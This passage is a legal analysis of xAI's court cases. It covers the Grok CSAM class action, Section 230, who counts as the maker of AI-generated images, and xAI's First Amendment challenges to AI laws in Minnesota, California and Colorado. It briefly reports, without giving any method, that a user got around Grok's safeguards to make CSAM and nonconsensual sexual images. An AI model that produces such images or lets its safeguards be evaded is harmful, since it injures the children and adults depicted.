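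xAI alleges that Harwood got around Grok's safeguards to make CSAM and nonconsensual sexual images, in breach of its terms of service. It wants unspecified damages and a permanent court order against him. It also wants him to cover its costs if the people in the images sue xAI. Its terms require users to indemnify the company, meaning to reimburse it, for claims arising from "your User Content or Outputs", as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes them. Techdirt found no sign that any of the alleged victims had sued xAI, and criticizes the company for blaming a user when Musk had joined in last winter's trend by having Grok put him in a bikini.

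An indemnity may let xAI recover damages from a user, but it does not remove any liability xAI has to the people in the pictures, who never agreed to it. Few users could repay even one award of $150,000. Courts are also often reluctant to let a company pass on the cost of its own deliberate wrongdoing, so xAI would have trouble recovering from the user if a jury found that it had knowingly produced CSAM.

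Suing the user is still consistent with the law xAI wants from Minnesota, which would apply to people who misuse Grok but not to the tool itself. Jane Doe 4's case shows the limits of that approach, because her stepfather is dead and she alleges that xAI withheld the information that would have identified him sooner.

### Does Section 230 protect xAI?

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. If a man posts a false accusation about his neighbor on X, the neighbor can sue the man but generally not X. Social networks rely on this protection to carry billions of posts without being liable for each one.

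A service loses section 230's protection for content that it is responsible for creating or developing, even "in part". The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind the judges in San José, applied this limit in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A website for finding roommates required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. The court held that section 230 did not protect the website for this, because it had helped to create the alleged housing discrimination. The website kept its protection for a blank box where users could write whatever they liked.

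The box where a Grok user types a request looks much like that blank box, but the roommate website displayed what people wrote, while Grok turns a lawful photograph and a sentence into an illegal picture. The class action plaintiffs stress that the uploaded photographs became unlawful only after xAI's software altered them. xAI's best reply would be that the user made the picture illegal by choosing the child and asking for the abuse, and that the software only carried out the request. The reply is weak because section 230 protects a company only if it is responsible for no part of the content, and Grok produces every pixel of the new image. At the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that section 230 does not protect content that AI generates. The two lawmakers who wrote the section have said much the same, though none of these remarks binds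 a court.

Section 230 does not prevent federal criminal prosecutions, and since 2018 it has allowed some civil claims over sex trafficking, which may be one reason the plaintiffs included a trafficking claim. But in *Does v. Reddit* (2022), the Ninth Circuit limited the trafficking exception to services whose own conduct violates the trafficking law. The claims about xAI's reports may be easier to pursue, because in *Doe v. Twitter* (2025) the same court let two young men sue the company that is now X over its delay in reporting CSAM, although section 230 barred most of their other claims.

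xAI does not rely on section 230 in Minnesota, where its only claim is under the First Amendment. The ban leaves the federal shield in place, as The Next Web's *xAI says the First Amendment protects the right to build 'nudify' tools* (2026) notes, so xAI could still raise it if someone sued under the ban. It is unclear whether the company has invoked section 230 against any of the people suing over Grok's images.

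### Who makes the image?

In its Minnesota case, xAI says that users create the images and that Grok Imagine is their tool. It takes the same view in its Texas suit against Harwood. The Texas complaint opens with a post in which Musk compared making illegal content with Grok to uploading it, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. By that comparison, Grok is like a website that only receives what users upload.

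The plaintiffs in the CSAM class action call the image "the model's own creation". They argue that the user types a request but has no control over how the software produces the picture, and that the picture could not exist without the software. This is a fair account of the technology, but it does not show that the user had no part in making the image, and the law does not require a single maker. If a customer orders counterfeit concert tickets from a print shop, both have a part in making them, and the shop's liability depends mostly on what it knew and how careful it was.

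xAI's positions in Minnesota and Texas therefore fit together, but they do not amount to a complete defense in California. A jury could accept that Jane Doe 4's stepfather made the images and still find that xAI produced and distributed them too.

xAI's account changes in its Colorado lawsuit, where it describes Grok's output as protected speech. It could still say that it expresses itself in designing the model, while users create the pictures. That answer works less well if xAI also wants section 230's protection, because a company that claims the output as its own speech can hardly say that somebody else provided all of it.

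The federal appeals court in Philadelphia drew that conclusion in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), after a ten-year-old girl died attempting a "blackout challenge" from a video that TikTok had recommended to her. The court held that section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were TikTok's own expression. Another appeals court reached a different result on Facebook's recommendations in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), so xAI would not necessarily lose its section 230 defense.

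Courts can stop a party from contradicting a position that it used to win. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), a dispute over a river boundary. The rule probably doesn't bind xAI yet, because xAI's only significant victory is the Eighth Circuit's injunction, and the court did not say whether it accepted xAI's account of who creates the images. Until a court accepts that account, opponents can quote xAI's statements against it but cannot use the rule to stop it from changing its position.

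xAI's opponents do not agree with one another either. Minnesota argues that the company only supplies a tool and does not speak. The class action plaintiffs argue that the company's model creates the picture. If the plaintiffs are right, xAI has a better claim to be speaking when Grok draws a lawful picture, such as a satire of a shirtless senator, and that would help it in Minnesota.

### What a First Amendment win in Minnesota would change

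If xAI won in Minnesota, courts would stop the state from enforcing all or part of the nudification ban. The CSAM plaintiffs do not rely on that ban. A ruling that it covers too many lawful pictures would not imply that illegal ones are protected, because an overbreadth challenge succeeds because of the protected speech a law suppresses.

A federal appeals court has already rejected a First Amendment defense to a claim like the plaintiffs'. Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer and expert witness, altered stock photographs of two girls to show courts how easily a computer could fake child pornography. The girls sued him under Masha's Law. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), the Sixth Circuit upheld awards of $150,000 to each girl, even though Boland had made the images to help defend people accused of crimes. But Boland knew what he was making, so the case does not help the plaintiffs prove what xAI knew.

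The complaint cites *Boland* and similar rulings from the Second and Fifth Circuits. It also cites *Shoemaker v. Taylor* (2013), but in that case the Ninth Circuit asked only whether a state court had contradicted clearly established Supreme Court precedent. A judge in San José may therefore still have to decide whether the First Amendment protects altered images of real children at all. xAI would gain little from a ruling that it does, since in *United States v. Anderson* the Eighth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to such an image and still ruled against the man who made it.

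A win in Minnesota could be more useful to xAI in the adults' class action. Many realistic fakes of adults are neither obscene nor CSAM, so the First Amendment may limit when the people in them can recover damages. A ruling that states may not punish an AI company without proof of fault would also give xAI an argument against strict liability for defective design. The Eighth Circuit's rulings do not bind California courts, but judges there could find its reasoning persuasive, whichever side wins. If the Eighth Circuit held that supplying an image generator is not speech, the adults' lawyers would cite that holding.

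Even in the CSAM case, the First Amendment could affect what a court orders xAI to do. The plaintiffs say the only sure way to stop Grok from making sexual images of children is to block all sexually explicit images. An order that broad would also block lawful pictures of invented adults, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* the Supreme Court refused to let the government suppress lawful images as a way to suppress illegal ones. xAI could use that argument to seek a narrower order, such as one requiring better filters and fuller reports to the police, but not to avoid paying damages for images of real children.

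## Other challenges by Musk's companies to state AI laws

Musk's companies are also bringing First Amendment challenges to AI laws in California and Colorado, and to a second law in Minnesota. xAI brought the California and Colorado lawsuits. Its sister company X Corp., which runs the social network X, brought the other Minnesota lawsuit.

| Law | What it does | Main speech argument | Rulings so far | Status in early December 2026 |
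|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minnesota's nudification ban** | Forbids companies to let users nudify images | Users have a right to make lawful images, and need a tool to do it | Injunction denied in September, granted on appeal in October | On hold during the appeal |
| **California's training data law** | Requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data | California is forcing xAI to speak | Injunction denied in March | In force during the appeal |
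| **Minnesota's election deepfake law** | Makes it a crime to share some deepfakes near an election | Minnesota is overriding X's choices about what to host | Section 230 claim rejected in December 2025 | In force, with no known ruling on X's free-speech claim |
| **Colorado's AI discrimination law** | Requires reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems | Developing Grok is itself expression | None on the Constitution | Colorado has agreed not to enforce it for now |

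### California's training data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires companies that offer generative AI systems to the public to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. xAI sued three days before the first deadline of 1 January 2026.

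California's AI training transparency law requires fairly little detail. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on one of her drawings might learn a dataset's source and collection dates, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, as *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. xAI nevertheless considers the information a trade secret. Supporters of the law compare the required summary to an ingredient label, according to *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance* (Swift, 2026).

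The free-speech argument in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) runs as follows:

1. Freedom of speech includes the freedom to stay silent, even about facts.
2. California is making xAI publish facts that it wants to keep secret. The law is therefore content-based and has to pass strict scrutiny.
3. The law also discriminates by viewpoint. It exempts AI systems for security, aviation and national defense, and it tries to influence Grok's output by exposing supposed bias in the training data.
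4. The law would fail even intermediate scrutiny, because consumers care about how well a model performs and only xAI's competitors could make use of the summary.

For the second step, xAI relies on *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of their money reached the charity. It also relies on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which X persuaded the Ninth Circuit to block a California law requiring social media companies to report on how they moderate content. The court applied strict scrutiny because the reports had to address politically charged subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. A summary of datasets is much less political than those reports.

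Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the training data law on 4 March 2026. He held that the summaries the law requires are probably commercial speech, which gets less protection, because they help people choose between AI products. He also rejected xAI's claim of viewpoint discrimination. The remark about biased data that xAI quoted came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the law itself, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

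Courts have two tests for commercial speech. The first, a form of intermediate scrutiny, comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a New York ban on advertising by electric utilities. The second comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about an Ohio rule that lawyers' advertisements had to mention costs that clients might owe. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a factual, uncontroversial disclosure if it is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that most disclosure laws survive that test.

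Bernal applied *Central Hudson* and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win under it, but he found that xAI had not shown this was likely. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that the company had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

xAI has a reasonable answer to this on appeal. It told the Ninth Circuit that Bernal had accepted that "consumer curiosity" is not a good enough reason for the law, then speculated that California might later prove a better one, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). Under *Central Hudson* the state has to justify its law, and in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), a case about a church that used a hallucinogenic tea, the Supreme Court held that whoever must prove a point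 at trial must also prove it at the injunction stage. The argument fails if *Zauderer* applies and the Ninth Circuit agrees with Bernal that the summaries are useful to customers. California calls them "classic commercial speech" in its own brief, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports.

Many outside groups have filed briefs supporting the state. In one, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and civil society groups argue for the *Zauderer* test and list people who might use the summaries, such as parents who want to know whether a chatbot's training data included child pornography. CAIDP, an AI policy group that also supports the law, reports in its guide *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply. Their efforts weaken xAI's claim that the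 law "threatens to gut the AI industry", although these competitors may have less to hide or may have published very little.

xAI again asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision on 18 November, and the court had not published a ruling by 28 November, Popular AI reports.

### Minnesota's election deepfake law

X sued Attorney General Ellison over Minnesota's election deepfake law in 2025, more than a year before xAI sued him. The law makes it a crime to share a realistic fake in the run-up to an election or party convention with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The person sharing it must also know that it is a deepfake or recklessly disregard that possibility.

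X argues that the law violates the First Amendment because it substitutes the state's judgment for the platform's about which political posts to carry. *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*, a commentary for lawyers, connects this argument to *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to display as expression. X also argues that section 230 overrides the state law.

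Judge Laura Provinzino paused X's constitutional claims while the Eighth Circuit considered *Kohls v. Ellison*, the earlier challenge to the same law, but let X proceed with its section 230 claim, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 she rejected that claim because X lacked standing. X had no evidence that it shares deepfakes to hurt a candidate or sway a vote, as its lawyer admitted in court. She described the company as "agnostic" about why users post deepfakes, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

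That description could also hurt X's free-speech claim. *Moody* protects a platform when it applies its own standards to users' posts, but X told the court it mostly leaves deepfakes for users to correct. xAI has the same difficulty in the nudification case when it says users create the images.

Under the standing ruling, X could not challenge the election law under section 230 because the law's intent requirement made X unlikely to break it. The nudification ban has no explicit fault requirement, so xAI can point to a more realistic threat. If Minnesota added the fault requirement that xAI wants, xAI would be safer but might find it harder to challenge the rest of the ban.

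The Eighth Circuit decided the *Kohls* appeal in February 2026 without ruling on whether the election law is constitutional. That decision removed the reason for delaying X's First Amendment claim, but there has been no known ruling on the claim since.

X has already defeated a California law on the same subject. The law required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Judge John Mendez ruled in August 2025 for X and the other challengers, who included content creators and a satire site. He relied on section 230 and did not decide the free-speech claim. Because the law put the duty directly on platforms, X did not have to show that it shared deepfakes with any particular intent.

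### Colorado's discrimination law and the Justice Department

Colorado's law applies to companies that develop or use AI systems for important decisions, such as who gets a mortgage, a job or a place at a university. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law was due to take effect. It argues that the law would force it to alter Grok, discriminates by viewpoint and burdens users' speech, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The viewpoint argument relies on the law's exemption for discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI also makes claims unrelated to speech, including one under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

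The free-speech argument works better for some uses of Grok than for others. If a user asks Grok whether the United States should pay reparations for slavery, a state that dictated the answer would be interfering with ideas. But when a bank uses Grok to rank mortgage applicants, the ranking determines who gets a loan. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring regulates conduct even if it forces an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. Colorado's law mainly covers decisions like the bank's. Minnesota's nudification ban applies to pictures, so in that respect it regulates speech more directly than Colorado's law does.

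The federal government has gone further in Colorado than in Minnesota. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit, its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argues that Colorado's law violates equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to promote diversity. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

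In the nudification case, the department filed only a statement of interest, possibly for a procedural reason. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the department into the Colorado case under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The act gives the United States a right to join equal-protection cases that its Attorney General certifies as important. xAI's only claim in Minnesota is about free speech, so the department can't use that route there. The administration may also be more eager to fight a law about diversity than one about fake nudes.

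Colorado cannot enforce its law for now, but no judge has ruled against it. The state, xAI and the Justice Department asked for a pause because legislators might replace the law, and a magistrate judge granted it on 27 April. Colorado may not start an investigation or seek penalties until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned motion for an injunction, and it can never penalize violations from before that date. xAI has to file the motion within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules, and it had not done so by 16 November. The pause also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session. One bill would have dropped the mandatory bias audits and delayed the law until January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026).

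### Who is speaking in each case?

xAI has its clearest claim to be a speaker in California, because the company itself has to write the summary and post it on its website. It does not need to show that AI output is speech, or that it may assert anyone else's rights. X has a weaker claim in the election case, since users make the posts and X only decides whether to carry them. In the nudification case xAI neither makes the request nor reviews the picture.

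Musk's companies generally have a weaker claim to be speaking where the law restricts speech more. xAI's claim is strongest against California's law, which does not stop anyone from saying anything. The election law punishes people for sharing certain posts, and the nudification ban can prevent an image from being made at all.

xAI's California motion also fits poorly with its claim in Minnesota that users create the images. In the motion, xAI wrote that AI models "create original content based on user prompts", and it referred to Grok's outputs as viewpoints. Minnesota could quote this to argue that xAI does more than supply a tool.

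### Why a fake of a candidate gets more protection than a fake nude

Suppose someone posts a deepfake of a candidate for governor admitting to taking a bribe. The video is false and may do real damage, but it is about who should govern, and the First Amendment protects speech on that subject most strongly. A law against such videos also lets officials prosecute their critics. The candidate can respond publicly, and reporters can investigate. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit relied partly on the fact that people can answer false claims this way when it struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly or recklessly false statements about ballot questions.

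A realistic fake nude of a nurse, made by a former boyfriend, contributes nothing to public debate. She can say it is fake, but that would draw more attention to it without making it less humiliating. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), a case about protests near a soldier's funeral, the Supreme Court said that restricting speech on purely private matters raises fewer constitutional concerns than restricting speech on public ones.

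This does not mean that the nudification ban automatically gets an easier test. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to California's restrictions on violent video games, which are not political speech either. The difference matters more when a court decides how strong the state's reasons are and how much valuable speech the law suppresses. Every prosecution under the election law would involve an election, while the nudification ban affects political speech only in cases such as the picture of a shirtless president. xAI's complaint concentrates on those cases, which make its lawsuit most like X's.

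### What one ruling could lend another

The two Minnesota cases could affect each other most, because the Eighth Circuit hears appeals in both. If it upheld the election law under strict scrutiny, Minnesota could argue that the ban on fake nudes is easier to justify, since it restricts less valuable speech to prevent a more personal harm. If the court struck down the election law, Minnesota could argue that the decision depended on that law's restriction of political speech. The decision would still hurt the state if the court held that any law that depends on what a realistic fake shows is content-based, because the nudification ban depends on that too.

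A ruling for xAI could likewise help X. If the Eighth Circuit let xAI assert the rights of users whose images it permits, X could ask to do the same for people who post political parody. A ruling based only on the nudification ban's lack of a fault requirement would not help X, because the election law already requires intent.

The California and Colorado cases are in other circuits, so Minnesota's courts would not have to follow them. A decision that developing an AI model is expression would still help xAI, which could cite it in Minnesota to claim a First Amendment right of its own. A decision on training data would be less relevant, unless the Ninth Circuit accepted xAI's theory that regulating a model's training data is a way of controlling the views in its output.

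### Defense of speech or escape from regulation?

These lawsuits by Musk's companies can be read as defending speech against careless laws. *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota* argues that even a well-intentioned state may not override a platform's choices unless its law passes the strictest test. The Cato Institute defends AI development as expression on similar grounds. Brett Shumate, who heads the Justice Department's Civil Division, takes this view of Colorado's law, saying such laws "force AI models to produce false results". The companies' record in court gives this reading some support, since the Ninth Circuit found a serious First Amendment problem in its 2024 decision on content moderation reports.

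Critics of the California lawsuit think xAI is using free speech to avoid ordinary product regulation. Karina Montoya (2026) of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, warns that governing AI will become much harder if companies can use the First Amendment to "shield basic facts about their products". Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, who says one could plausibly conclude that xAI "doesn't want government disclosure requirements for AI, period". It also quotes Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who thinks xAI will probably lose but that a win could end a whole method of regulation.

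The critics' reading fits California better than Minnesota. xAI's main argument in California would subject many factual disclosures to strict scrutiny by default. Even the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, a free-speech organization, has sided against xAI, arguing in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give people accurate information about products. In Minnesota, however, xAI has asked for exceptions and a narrower definition that would leave much of the ban in place, and some civil liberties groups share its concerns about the wording.

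xAI's two lawsuits also conflict on policy. Courts often treat a disclosure requirement as a milder alternative to a ban. For example, Minnesota could have required image generators to publish how often their filters fail to stop fake nudes. xAI could cite such a rule in the Minnesota case as a less restrictive option, but its argument in California would make that rule hard to defend.
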